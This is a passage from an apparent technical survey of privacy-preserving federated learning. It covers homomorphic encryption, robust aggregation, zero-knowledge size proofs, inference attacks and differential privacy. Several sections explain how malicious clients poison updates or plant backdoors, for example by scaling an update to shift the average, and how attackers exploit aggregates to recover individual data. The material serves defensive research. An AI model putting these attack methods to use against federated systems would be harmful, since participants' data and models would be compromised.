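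Homomorphic encryption does not help if the TEE can decrypt individual updates. Su and colleagues have drones encrypt their updates with CKKS, but the server decrypts and aggregates them inside a TEE. Ordinary encryption would keep the updates just as secret in transit, with much smaller messages. If the TEE only added ciphertexts and the clients kept the decryption key, an attacker who broke into the TEE could falsify the average but could not read an update without getting the clients to decrypt it.

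## Harmful updates from authenticated clients

Checks on the aggregator show that it added up the updates the clients sent, but those updates may be harmful. A registered client can sign any update, and the signature will be valid. An update may be harmful because the client is dishonest, an attacker has taken over its computers, or someone has mislabelled its data.

In the running example, client A has a tenth of the data, and B and C together contribute 0.36 to the first weight of the global model. If A wants the average to be 5 instead of 0.45, it sends 46.4 instead of 0.90, because 0.1 × 46.4 + 0.36 = 5. It can reach any other value in the same way. An aggregator that could read the updates would notice 46.4 next to the other clients' 0.60 and 0.30. Semantic security prevents the aggregator from noticing, because an encryption of 46.4 looks just like an encryption of 0.90.

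Poisoning means sending updates meant to damage or manipulate the global model. An untargeted attack makes the whole model worse, which people usually notice. A targeted attack plants a backdoor, which makes the model give wrong answers for certain inputs but otherwise work normally. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter et al., 2021) showed that one client out of 30 or 40 could plant a backdoor in a single round if nothing limited the size of its update. Defences usually compare the clients' updates with one another. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia et al., 2021) points out that this comparison requires the updates' exact values, which homomorphic encryption hides.

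### Averages that resist outliers

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a minority of clients cannot move far. Suppose five clients with equal shares send 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 46.4 for one weight. The ordinary average is 9.65. Three robust rules give much more sensible results:

| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate median | Take the middle value for each weight | 0.50 |
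| Trimmed mean | For each weight, drop the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values and average the rest (here $f = 1$) | 0.52 |
| Krum | Choose the one update that is closest to its neighbours | 0.50 |

Krum compares whole updates. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and chooses the update with the smallest total. Here $n - f - 2 = 2$, so the total is 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125 for 0.50 and over 4,000 for 46.4.

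A fourth rule, FLTrust, needs a small trusted data set, on which the server trains a reference update $u_0$. The server rescales each client's update $u_i$ to the length of $u_0$ and gives it the weight $\max(0, \cos(u_i, u_0))$, where the cosine measures how closely the two updates agree in direction. If the reference is (0.3, 0.4), an update of (30, 40) shrinks to (0.3, 0.4), and an update of (−3, −4) gets a weight of 0.

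These rules can also reject honest clients. A hospital with unusual patients may look like an outlier, and Krum keeps only one client's update. Attackers who know the rule can keep their updates just inside its limits. *SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Fang and colleagues, who found that such attacks substantially weakened rules that researchers had considered robust.

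### Why encrypted numbers are hard to compare

Because Paillier cannot multiply or compare encrypted numbers, it cannot compute the distances that Krum needs or sort weights to find a median.

CKKS can compute those distances with a single multiplication in sequence, but choosing the smallest requires comparisons. A comparison jumps from one answer to the other when the difference crosses zero, and polynomials, which are all that CKKS can compute, change smoothly. The server can approximate the jump by repeatedly applying a polynomial such as

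$$f(x) = \frac{3x - x^3}{2},$$

which pushes numbers between −1 and 1 away from zero, towards −1 or 1. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998.

Each repetition takes two multiplications in sequence, so the eight repetitions take 16. At 40 bits per multiplication, plus 60 bits for the result, the modulus needs 700 bits and the ring degree has to be 32,768. Starting from 0.01 takes about six more repetitions, which raises the modulus to 1,180 bits, above the 881-bit limit for that ring degree. Better polynomials need fewer multiplications, but sorting many values also requires many comparisons in sequence.

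### Decrypting only what the rule needs

Most practical systems avoid encrypted sorting by letting someone decrypt the distances. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Lancelot*, use a key centre that holds the decryption key:

1. The server computes the encrypted distances between the clients' models and sends them to the key centre.
2. The key centre decrypts and sorts them, and returns an encrypted list of ones and zeros that marks the chosen clients.
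3. The server multiplies the models by this list and adds them up, without learning whom the key centre chose.
4. The key centre decrypts the result and sends it to the clients.

This needs a multiplicative depth of only three. For ResNet-34, an image classifier with 21 million weights, Jiang and colleagues compared the computing time per epoch with that of OpenFHE, a standard encryption library:

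| Rule | Clients | Unencrypted | OpenFHE | Lancelot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 30 seconds | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates | 50 | 41 seconds | 3.9 days | 3.9 hours |
| Median client by distance | 100 | 81 seconds | 11 days | 12.4 hours |

Lancelot is over 20 times faster than OpenFHE, partly because it runs on GPUs. Ten hospitals could accept a nine-minute wait, but with 100 clients Lancelot is still about 550 times slower than unencrypted aggregation. The claim of "zero information leakage" holds only for the server. The key centre learns how far apart every pair of models is and, like any key authority, could decrypt every update the server passed to it.

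*PRoVeFL* removes the key centre by splitting the decryption key between two or more servers. The servers jointly generate a secret positive number $r$ that none of them knows, and the clients multiply their encrypted updates by it. The servers can then decrypt the differences between updates and sort them unencrypted, because multiplying by $r$ does not change their order. If $r$ is 7, the first weights of A, B and C (0.90, 0.60 and 0.30) produce differences of 2.1 between A and B and 2.1 between B and C. The servers learn the order and that the gaps are equal, but not the original size of the gaps.

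A client that colludes with a server could work out $r$ from its own masked values, so PRoVeFL also adds random offsets too small to change the order. A more basic weakness is in how the design lets the servers check each other's work. Every client publishes $g^w$ for each weight $w$, with no random factor to hide it. The security proof assumes that $w$ is hard to find from $g^w$, which is true only if $w$ could be any of an enormous number of values. A weight rounded to 16 bits has 65,536 possible values, and anyone can try them all. The server in RoFL recovers 262,000 small exponents in 0.39 seconds as a routine step.

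With 100,000 weights, 200 clients and two servers, PRoVeFL's traffic was 26 GB for Krum, 5.9 GB for the trimmed mean and 0.53 GB for FLTrust, which compares each client's update only with the reference. The Krum figure may be too low, because it is only twice that for 100 clients, although Krum has four times as many pairs of clients to compare. On the CIFAR-10 image set, accuracy stayed near 90% even when 40% of clients were malicious.

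Other systems also generate a lot of traffic. For ResNet-18 with 128 clients, *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) reports 77 to 154 GB during setup and another 1.05 to 1.66 GB during aggregation, depending on the rule.

Compressing the updates before comparing them reduced computation by a factor of 25 to 35 and traffic by a factor of 17 in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025). Clients hide their full updates with additive masks, and only the defence uses Paillier. The defence still worked with updates compressed to a ten-thousandth of their length, or 100 numbers for a million weights. However, attackers who know the compression method in advance could look for harmful updates that appear normal once compressed.

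### Proving that an update is small

Another approach keeps the ordinary average but makes each client prove that its update is within a size limit. Size is usually measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the running example, A's training changed the two weights by 0.40 and 0.10, so its update has a norm of 0.41. If the limit is 0.5 and A's update counts for a tenth of the average, A can move the average by at most 0.05 per round. The system also has to fix or cap A's share, or A could increase it by claiming to have more examples.

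These are zero-knowledge proofs, so the server learns only that the update meets the limit. Lycklama and colleagues add them to masked aggregation. For each weight $w$, the client sends a commitment $(g^w h^r, g^r)$, where the random $r$ both hides $w$ and serves as its mask. The client then proves that every weight lies within an allowed range. To limit the L2 norm, it also commits to the squares of the weights and proves that their sum is small enough.

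The range proof is still necessary in that case because the arithmetic is modular. For example, 45 squared is 2,025, which reduces to 5 modulo 101, so a large weight could pass as a small one.

If a proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client without seeing any of its weights. For 262,000 weights, the proofs required:

| | Limit on each weight | Limit on the L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
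| Client with 16 virtual processors | 154 s | 157 s |
| Client with 2 virtual processors | 477 s | 514 s |
| Upload per client | 51 MB | 75 MB |

The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client's proofs. For the limit on individual weights, the server can wait until the client has committed to its update and then ask for proofs on only a random sample of the weights. This cut the stronger client's time from 154 seconds to 9. Sampling assumes that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its weights. It does not work for the L2 norm, because a single oversized weight could make the sum wrap around.

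These proofs are much harder to combine with lattice encryption such as CKKS. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues on 8,192 weights, proofs took 5.5 seconds with the elliptic-curve commitments and 4.7 hours with lattice ciphertexts. A different proof system reduced the lattice time to 208 seconds, but it requires a trusted setup.

Later schemes try to reduce the computation and communication that such proofs require. *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that RoFL needs a commitment for every weight and that traffic in another scheme, EIFFeL, grows with the square of the number of clients. RiseFL, presented in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023), checks the inner products of each update with several random vectors. These products are very likely to be large if the update is large. For $d$ weights, this reduces the number of computationally intensive cryptographic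 operations from the order of $d$ to the order of $d/\log d$.

*Armadillo* (2025) turns the limit into an equation. Every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, so a client can show that $x$ is at most $B$ by finding four integers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for which

$$B^2 - x^2 = a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2.$$

If $B$ is 5 and $x$ is 3, then $B^2 - x^2$ is 16, which equals $2^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 + 2^2$. If $x$ is 6, the difference is negative and can't be a sum of integer squares. The same method works for the norm of a whole vector. The client also has to prove that all the numbers are small enough not to wrap around.

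PRoVeFL reports that checking size limits on 818,000 weights takes 1.1 seconds and 16 MB, compared with 4,742 seconds and 11.4 GB for RoFL. The comparison is unfair because RoFL uses a single server, while PRoVeFL needs at least two, one of which must be honest. The 16 MB also seems to leave out the values $g^w$, which would take up at least 26 MB per client at 32 bytes each.

### What an attacker can do within the limit

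Size limits work against attacks that depend on one very large update. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, a suitable limit stopped a single client from planting a backdoor in one round. They recommend setting the limit at 1.5 times the median size of the clients' updates. The median stays reliable even if some clients lie about the size of their updates, and it falls as training converges.

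An attacker that takes part in every round can still succeed if its backdoor targets unusual inputs, such as sevens written with a crossbar. With one malicious client in each round, such backdoors worked half the time after 75 rounds for digits and 500 for CIFAR-10. Backdoors for common inputs worked less than 10% of the time, because honest clients had many similar examples and their training kept correcting the model. When the attacker controlled about a quarter of the clients in each round of the digit test, even backdoors for common inputs worked more than half the time.

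Lycklama and colleagues argue that no limit on update size can prevent attacks on rare inputs without also stopping the model from learning honest clients' rare cases. They consider such attacks unlikely in practice, because a server that picks clients at random from hundreds of thousands of phones will seldom pick the same attacker repeatedly. That reasoning does not apply to ten hospitals that all take part in every round. The hospitals may also be training together because they want the model to learn rare cases.

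### Functional encryption and SRFed

With functional encryption, a key holder can give out a special key that reveals one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, uses this to let a single server inspect encrypted models. The system, published in February 2026, works as follows:

1. Each client encrypts its model with a scheme based on the same assumption as Paillier. It also sends keys that reveal the inner product of each layer with the same layer of the current global model.
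2. The server divides each result by the length of the global layer. This gives one number per layer, which measures how far the client's layer extends in the direction of the global one.
3. The server groups clients with similar numbers and rejects the group whose members agree least with one another.
4. The remaining clients are averaged using a second set of keys, which reveals only their sum.

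Lu trained a small image classifier on MNIST's handwritten digits with 20 clients for 100 rounds. Training took 28.7 hours, compared with 67.7 hours for ShieldFL, an earlier system based on homomorphic encryption. Lu's system took longer to encrypt a model, 28 seconds instead of 19, but it inspected and added the models much faster.

In one test, half the clients labelled zeros as fours, and the mix of digits varied widely between clients. SRFed's model still recognised 70% of zeros. The other six methods recognised almost none, yet their overall accuracy stayed above 80%, so overall accuracy can easily hide a targeted attack. SRFed also did better than the others on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy on the targeted class fell steadily when the clients' data differed most.

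The privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol and does not collude with any client. The server chooses which clients to include in the sum, so a malicious server could include just one and read its model. SRFed adds the same secret number to every weight to hide the global model from the server. That number must be small enough not to disturb the grouping, so it hides very little. Because the server always rejects one group, it discards honest clients' work even when nobody is attacking.

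### What each defence gives up

Each of these defences either reveals more than the average or requires trust in an additional party:

| System | What it reveals beyond the average | Trust it requires for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Lancelot | Distances between all pairs of models, to the key centre | The key centre does not collude with the server |
| PRoVeFL | Order and relative size of differences, to the servers; weights can also be guessed from published values | At least one server is honest |
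| RoFL | Whether each update is within the limit, and its size if clients report it | Only a limited share of clients collude with the server |
| SRFed | One number per layer for each client, to the server | The server is honest and colludes with no client |

RoFL reveals the least and needs only one server, but its proofs are slow and it accepts any update within the limit. Systems with several servers can apply stronger rules, but they need independent organisations to run them. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that this had proved difficult to arrange, even with a non-profit as the second operator.

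Test results also depend on what attackers are allowed to do in the test. Soomro and colleagues combine additively homomorphic encryption with a statistical check on updates to detect intrusions in networks of connected devices. They report up to 99% accuracy and run tests in which up to half the clients are malicious. But they assume malicious clients neither cooperate nor adapt to the defence, and an attacker who had taken over half the devices would probably make them do both.

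Morona-Mínguez and colleagues assume semi-honest clients partly because they consider it unclear whether robust rules are compatible with existing private aggregation. In a federation of a few hospitals, that assumption may be better than a robust rule that rejects updates from the hospital with the most unusual patients.

### What signatures add

Signatures cannot show that a client computed its update honestly, but they do show which key signed it. If a client's size proof fails, the coordinator can revoke that key. Without signatures, an attacker could submit bad updates in another client's name and get that client excluded.

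The aggregator can also use registered keys to limit how often each client takes part. The rare-input backdoor for digits took 75 consecutive rounds to reach a 50% success rate, so limiting each client to one round in ten would slow such an attack considerably. This limit is practical for phones but not for ten hospitals whose data the model needs in every round. An attacker with several registered identities could get around it.

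If a backdoor comes to light months later, the coordinator can use stored, signed ciphertexts to look for its source. For ten hospitals that each send 30 MB in 200 rounds, the archive takes up 60 GB. Signatures identify who sent each ciphertext, but someone still has to find out which one was harmful. There are two ways to do this while the updates remain encrypted:

- *The key holders decrypt the suspect's updates.* In a threshold scheme, enough clients have to agree, and they may expose an innocent client's data. If the clients delete their keys after every round, this is impossible.
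- *The suspect reveals its own update.* In the toy Paillier example, A can disclose its message, 9, and its random number, 2. Anyone can encrypt 9 again with that number, get 788 and compare it with the ciphertext A signed. No other message and random number produce 788, so A cannot lie. A has to have kept its random numbers, and the clients' contract should say what happens if it refuses.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues make tracing easier by giving up the secrecy of individual updates. In their protocol, clients encrypt updates for the manager and pass them along a chain of other clients, so the manager can read each update but does not know who made it. Each client signs what it forwards and names the recipient, so blame for a bad update can pass back along the chain to the client that made it, which loses reputation. Clients with a low reputation have more trouble getting their updates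 accepted. The manager can still run gradient inversion on each update, although it cannot tell whose data it has recovered.

Even a fully decrypted update may not show whether the client that sent it was malicious or careless. Lycklama and colleagues found that attackers could plant backdoors for rare inputs by training normally on mislabelled data. The resulting update is exactly what the training program should produce from that data, so a hospital that made the same labelling errors through carelessness would have sent the same update.

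## What the decrypted model still reveals

Homomorphic encryption can hide the global model from the aggregator, but clients can still copy it because, in ordinary federated averaging, each client decrypts the weights every round to train them. Claims that a system "protects the model weights" often leave this distinction unclear.

In *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025), the institutions mask their models so that the aggregator cannot read the models or their sum. The institutions then remove the remaining mask and have a readable global model. As Kanpak and colleagues point out, anyone with a readable model can inspect it, use it without limit, pass it on and attack it. The encryption does not prevent this, although a contract can forbid it.

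### Recovering an update by subtraction

With only two clients, each can calculate the other's update from the average. Suppose A and B train together with 100 and 300 examples, and their local values for the first weight are 0.90 and 0.60. The average is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.675. A subtracts its own contribution, 0.225, and divides the remaining 0.45 by B's share, 0.75, to get B's exact value, 0.60. A can then run gradient inversion on B's update despite the encryption.

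In a larger group, recovering one client's update takes a coalition of all the other clients. A smaller coalition learns only the combined update of everyone outside it.

Changes in membership can expose a client even without collusion. Suppose A, B and C take part in one round, and only A and B in the next. The average for one model weight is 0.45 over 1,000 examples in the first round and 0.675 over 400 in the second. Multiplying each average by its number of examples gives 450 and 270. Dividing the difference, 180, by C's 600 examples gives C's value, 0.30. This is exact only if A and B send the same weights in both rounds. If their weights rise by 0.02 between rounds, the estimate for C is off by about 0.013. The method therefore works best late in training, when weights change slowly.

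Each round's average gives the attacker another linear equation in the clients' individual models. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) shows that a server can recover those models from many rounds of equations if it knows who took part in each round. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) shows that a server without this information can reconstruct it from the averages and from records of how often each client participated, which federated systems commonly collect.

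An attacker may need only a few features of an update. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that isolating such features identified members more accurately than reconstructing whole updates. A coordinator can limit all these attacks by always selecting clients in the same groups of, say, ten, so that subtraction reveals at most a group's total.

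If only one client changed a value, the sum at that position is that client's update, so no subtraction is needed to recover it. Suimon and colleagues describe how a malicious server can cause this by sending out a model that makes the other clients' updates zero in chosen positions. Their remedy reveals a position in the sum only if a minimum number of clients contributed to it. However, the server and the clients who help unmask the sum then learn which positions each client changed.

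### Finding records and properties in an averaged model

Averaging many updates makes subtraction harder, but the model may still have memorised individual records. Kanpak and colleagues tested this on public models that ten clients had adapted. They used a likelihood-ratio attack, which trains many imitation models with and without a given record and checks which group the real model resembles more. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record not used in training, which is 0.5 for guessing.

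When the clients averaged both the final layer and a set of weights added inside the network, the AUC was 0.690 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.579 on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions. At a threshold that wrongly labeled 1% of non-members as members, the attacker correctly identified 7.2% to 8.5% of members for the images and 4.3% to 5.3% for the questions. Guessing would identify 1%.

The attack failed when the clients shared only a final layer. Kanpak and colleagues gave the attacker that layer in readable form, trained 64 imitation federations for each setting and tested 2,000 records. The AUC on three text tasks was between 0.49 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The layer is a simple linear map trained for 200 steps on thousands of examples, so it has little capacity to memorise any one person's data. The researchers did not run this test on the images, where the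 larger model had leaked most.

*Res-MIA* (2026) tests membership without training any imitation models. It uses only the outputs of the final global model, so any client could run it. Membership can also leak from results that aren't neural networks. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a test for a study that publishes only common patterns in donors' immune cells. The patterns tend to fit the donors used to find them slightly better than other people, so an attacker can measure how well they fit a particular person to guess whether that person was a donor.

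Property inference looks for a general fact about the training data, such as how common a diagnosis is. According to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), it can work on the global model even when clients hide their individual updates. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) describes the risk as generally low because such facts do not concern one person. The exception is a client whose data all come from one person, such as a phone that stores its owner's health measurements.

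Totals can also reveal properties of a single client's data. If a federation publishes how many examples of each class it has, all clients but one can combine their counts, subtract them from the totals, and learn how many patients with each diagnosis the last hospital treated. Kanpak and colleagues keep these totals encrypted for this reason.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a released result, whatever attack they use. Take two data sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one person's data. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $V$ of possible results,

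$$P(M(D) \in V) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(M(D') \in V) + \delta.$$

The parameter $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often $10^{-5}$. If it is negligible, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether someone's data was included can guess correctly with probability at most $e^\epsilon/(1+e^\epsilon)$.

To achieve this for a sum of updates, each client first clips its update, scaling it down if its norm exceeds a limit $C$. One client can then change the sum by at most $C$. For $\epsilon$ below 1, it is enough to add Gaussian noise to every weight with standard deviation

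$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}.$$

With $C = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9.7. Averaging over 1,000 clients reduces this to 0.0097 per weight, but averaging over ten hospitals leaves 0.97, nearly as large as the largest change a hospital may make to any weight. Hospitals can protect individual patients with less noise than it would take to hide a whole hospital's data.

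Kanpak and colleagues cite the accuracy that FedAUXfdp, a one-round system with differential privacy, lost on CIFAR-10 images. The middle column applies the formula for even odds:

| ε | Attacker's highest success rate | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.6 points |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.9 points |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 41.3 points |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 62.6 points |

Kanpak and colleagues use a looser bound, under which an $\epsilon$ of 1 would not restrict the attacker at all. They therefore make differential privacy look less useful than it is.

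The differential privacy guarantee weakens with every release, because the values of $\epsilon$ add up. *SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026) combined differential privacy with selective CKKS encryption to train a model that recognises distracted drivers. Its $\epsilon$ of 4 in each of 120 rounds adds up to 480. A tighter calculation reduced the total to 48.9, but $e^{48.9}$ is more than $10^{21}$, so even the lower figure guarantees almost nothing. Encryption added only 8% to 10% to the running time, partly because clients sent the smaller changes unencrypted.

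### Adding noise before or after encryption

Encryption lets each client add less noise. Suppose the sum of the updates needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. The variances of independent noise add up, so each of 100 clients can add noise with a standard deviation of 1 before encrypting. That is too little to protect a single update, but nobody can read the individual updates. Without encryption, each client would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in the sum would have a standard deviation of 100. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) describes this approach for masked updates.

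Colluding clients can subtract their own noise. If 50 of the 100 do so, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of only 7.1, so designers have to add extra noise. A malicious client can also leave out its noise without the others noticing.

Alternatively, the aggregator can add all the noise once to the encrypted sum. It then knows the noise, so it must not see the decrypted result or reveal the noise to any client. CKKS's own encryption noise cannot replace this noise, because designers keep it too small to affect the model and do not calibrate it to hide anyone's data.

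### Accuracy with noise and with encryption

The Swedish heart study tested differential privacy and homomorphic encryption separately and left combining them to future work. In the version with differential privacy, Sharma and colleagues had each county clip its update, select the larger changes with a noisy threshold and add noise to them before sending. Here the AUC measures how well the model ranks future patients above other people, and sensitivity is the share of future patients it flagged:

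| Method | Network: AUC | Network: sensitivity | Network: time | Regression: AUC | Regression: sensitivity | Regression: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, no protection | 0.680 | 18.4% | 10.5 h | 0.663 | 20.4% | 1,181 s |
| Differential privacy | 0.657 | 7.9% | 17.4 h | 0.623 | 1.8% | 1,154 s |
| CKKS encryption | 0.686 | 19.0% | 17.7 h | 0.664 | 20.5% | 1,117 s |
| Pooled data | 0.672 | 16.6% | 7 s | 0.670 | 20.5% | 2.5 s |

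With noise, the regression missed nearly all future patients, even though its $\epsilon$ was 10,000, far too high to guarantee any privacy. The network's $\epsilon$ was 1 per round, so the total could reach 250 over 250 rounds. Sharma and colleagues prefer encryption for this application because it preserved accuracy. However, encryption does not limit what the counties can learn from the decrypted model, so it cannot replace differential privacy.

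The running times are a poor measure of encryption's overhead. Encrypting and decrypting the network's updates took 0.02 seconds per round, or five seconds over the whole run, which cannot explain seven extra hours. The four sites used different machines and waited for the slowest one in every round. For the regression, Sharma and colleagues report encrypted updates of 1.8 KB, but one ciphertext with their settings takes up about 287 KB, so it is unclear what those runs encrypted.

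Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, propose training entirely under encryption and adding noise only to the copies that clients decrypt. Training continues from the noiseless encrypted model, so the noise does not build up. They compared this with adding noise to every update, using handwriting from 100 people, five of whom trained in each of 500 rounds:

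| | Test loss | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in every update, lower noise | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| Noise only in the final model, lower noise | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| Noise in every update, higher noise | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| Noise only in the final model, higher noise | 1.09 | 4.32 |

Encrypted training also prevents colluding clients from isolating another client's update. If clients can read their own updates, a coalition of all but one can subtract those updates from the aggregate and recover the last client's noisy update. In this design, clients cannot read even their own updates, so the coalition sees only the noisy average. At the lower noise level, when clients decrypted a noisy copy of the model after every round, the estimated $\epsilon$ rose to 8.43, close to that of the ordinary method.

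These values of $\epsilon$ are estimates based on how well one kind of attack performed in 4,000 training runs, and a better attack could raise them. Yıldırım and colleagues ran the training unencrypted because encrypting all those runs would have taken far too long. They used a separate simulation to check that encryption would barely affect the loss.

### Keeping the model encrypted throughout training

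*POSEIDON* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) trains a model that nobody ever decrypts. The clients split a CKKS key among themselves and encrypt the starting weights. Each client then runs its own unencrypted data through the encrypted network, calculates encrypted gradients and sends them to be added, which produces the next encrypted model. As in HE-OFT, only the person who asks for a prediction can decrypt it. Even if all but one of the clients collude, they can't learn the weights, provided they follow the protocol.

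Training a small fully connected network on MNIST's handwritten digits with ten clients took 1.4 hours and reached 89.9% accuracy. Training on pooled, unencrypted data reached 92.1%, and clients training alone reached 87.8%. Training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients would take an estimated 175 hours.

Encrypted averaging is far cheaper because the clients train on readable weights and the aggregator only adds. The MNIST network has about 55,000 weights, which fit into 14 ciphertexts with 4,096 slots each. Averaging ten such updates takes 126 additions, or a few milliseconds at the speeds that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues measured. POSEIDON instead has to do all of the training under encryption, which is slow for several reasons:

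- *Multiplications.* By the formula of Sav and colleagues, one forward and backward pass through three layers takes 27 multiplications in sequence if the activation functions are polynomials of degree three. Averaging takes at most one.
- *Bootstrapping.* Their ciphertexts allow about six multiplications in sequence, so each pass needs about five refreshes. Every client has to take part in each refresh.
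- *Rotations.* Multiplying matrices means moving numbers between slots. The operation this requires is about 100 times slower than an addition, as is bootstrapping.
- *Activation functions.* The clients have to replace functions such as ReLU with polynomials, which take extra multiplications and can reduce accuracy.

*ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025) reduces the number of sequential multiplications by training parts of the network with local error signals instead of passing one error back through every layer. It trains on a single server without help from the data owners. Pirillo and Colombo note that CKKS bootstrapping allows more multiplications but does not remove the accumulated noise, so errors can still build up.

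Even a permanently encrypted model reveals something through its answers. Kanpak and colleagues found that someone who receives only labels can build a copy of their final layer that agrees with it 90% of the time, using three to five queries per weight. Sav and colleagues do not cover attacks through predictions in their guarantee, and suggest adding noise to the answers. Yıldırım and colleagues object that each noisy answer uses up more of the privacy budget. If the clients instead add noise to the model once and release it, people can query it as often as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee.

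### What encryption leaves visible

The aggregator can learn a good deal without decrypting anything:

| Visible information | What it can reveal | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part in each round | Enough to separate individual updates from the averages | Select clients in fixed groups |
| When updates arrive | How much data a client has, or how fast its computer is | Send at fixed times |
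| Size and number of messages | The size of the model, or how many weights a client chose to encrypt | Pad messages to a fixed size |
| Number of examples | How many patients or customers a client has | Encrypt the counts |

In the Swedish study, neural network updates arrived after an average of 246 seconds from Stockholm and 54 seconds from the other counties. Stockholm had 418,000 records and the others had between 68,000 and 99,000, so the server could have guessed from the timing alone which client was the largest.

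Selective encryption can reveal more. In SecureDrive-FL, each client sends an unencrypted list of the weights that changed enough to need encryption. If one of those weights belongs to a rare word or an unusual diagnosis, the list may reveal that the client's data contained that word or diagnosis.

Clients can hide their example counts from the aggregator by encrypting them along with their updates. Each client multiplies its weights by its count, then encrypts and sends both the results and the count. The aggregator adds up the weighted values and the counts separately, and the clients decrypt the totals and divide. In the running example, the totals for the first weight are 450 and 1,000, which give the correct average of 0.45.

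## What the cryptography costs on phones, single-board computers and microcontrollers

Most published timings for encrypted federated learning come from servers, laptops and desktop computers, even when the intended clients are phones or sensors. Correia and colleagues, for example, designed their hybrid encryption for small connected devices but timed it on a cloud processor. *Secure Federated Intrusion Detection for Resource-Constrained IoT Devices Using Lightweight Cryptography* (Tursynbek, Albanbay and colleagues, 2026) lists six earlier systems for protecting updates. Five ran on desktop processors, on GPUs or in simulation, and the sixth on unspecified devices.

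Software tested on a fast computer may not run at all on a small one. In *SEAL-Embedded*, Natarajan and Dai (2021) measured the memory that desktop libraries use to encrypt 2,048 numbers as one CKKS ciphertext. Microsoft SEAL needed 5.0 MB and PALISADE 2.4 MB, but many microcontrollers have only 256 KB.

Besides setting aside this memory, a client has to store its keys, encrypt the update, hash and sign the ciphertexts, upload them, and then download and decrypt the average. All of this uses energy. Encryption can be the slowest step on a slow chip, while sending and receiving data by radio usually takes longest on a faster one.

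### Phones

Arapakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *P4L*, built a system in which nearby phones average their models over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi Direct, without a server. With three phones it works like this:

1. Phone A encrypts its weights with its own Paillier key, signs the message and sends it to phone B.
2. B checks the signature, adds its own weights to the ciphertexts, signs the result and passes it to C.
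3. C does the same and returns the total to A.
4. A decrypts the total, divides it by three and sends the average to the others, with a proof that it decrypted correctly.

On Google's Pixel 3a, 4 and 5, a round with the smallest possible group took less than four seconds and used less than 3 mAh, about a thousandth of a typical phone battery. The image classifier had about two million trainable weights, but the number the phones shared varied between tests, and the paper does not give the key length. With 64 bits per weight and a 2,048-bit key, two million weights would fill about 63,000 ciphertexts. Encrypting them all in four seconds would allow about 0.06 milliseconds each, but even a desktop processor takes several milliseconds per encryption at that key length. The phones probably shared far fewer weights or used a much shorter key.

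Phone A can also decrypt anything encrypted with its key. If it intercepts B's message to C, it can decrypt the sum of A's and B's models and subtract its own to get B's. The design therefore depends on encrypted links between the phones as well as on its stated assumption that they do not collude.

Nam, Moitra and colleagues address resource-limited devices in a newer paper, *Rhychee-FL*, but ran their tests on an Apple M1 Pro, a laptop chip. They replaced the neural network with a much simpler model that turns each input into a vector of 2,000 numbers and keeps one such vector for each class. Training consists mostly of comparing and adding vectors. For handwritten digits, the model has 20,000 numbers and reached 96% accuracy. Encrypting and decrypting it with CKKS took 86 milliseconds per round. At a ring degree of 8,192, a 61-bit modulus was enough, which makes the update about 0.62 MB.

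Nam and colleagues also considered radio errors, which matter more with encryption because one wrong bit can make a ciphertext decrypt to nonsense. With ten clients on a noisy 5G channel, they calculated that the network's 32-bit checksum would miss an error about once every 37 days. A signature over the ciphertext's digest would catch such an error.

### Hyb-Agg on a Raspberry Pi

The 8 GB Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer with a 1.5 GHz processor, can run ordinary encryption libraries. Emmaka and Tran (2025), in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation*, used one to test Hyb-Agg, which combines multi-key CKKS with masks that cancel in the sum.

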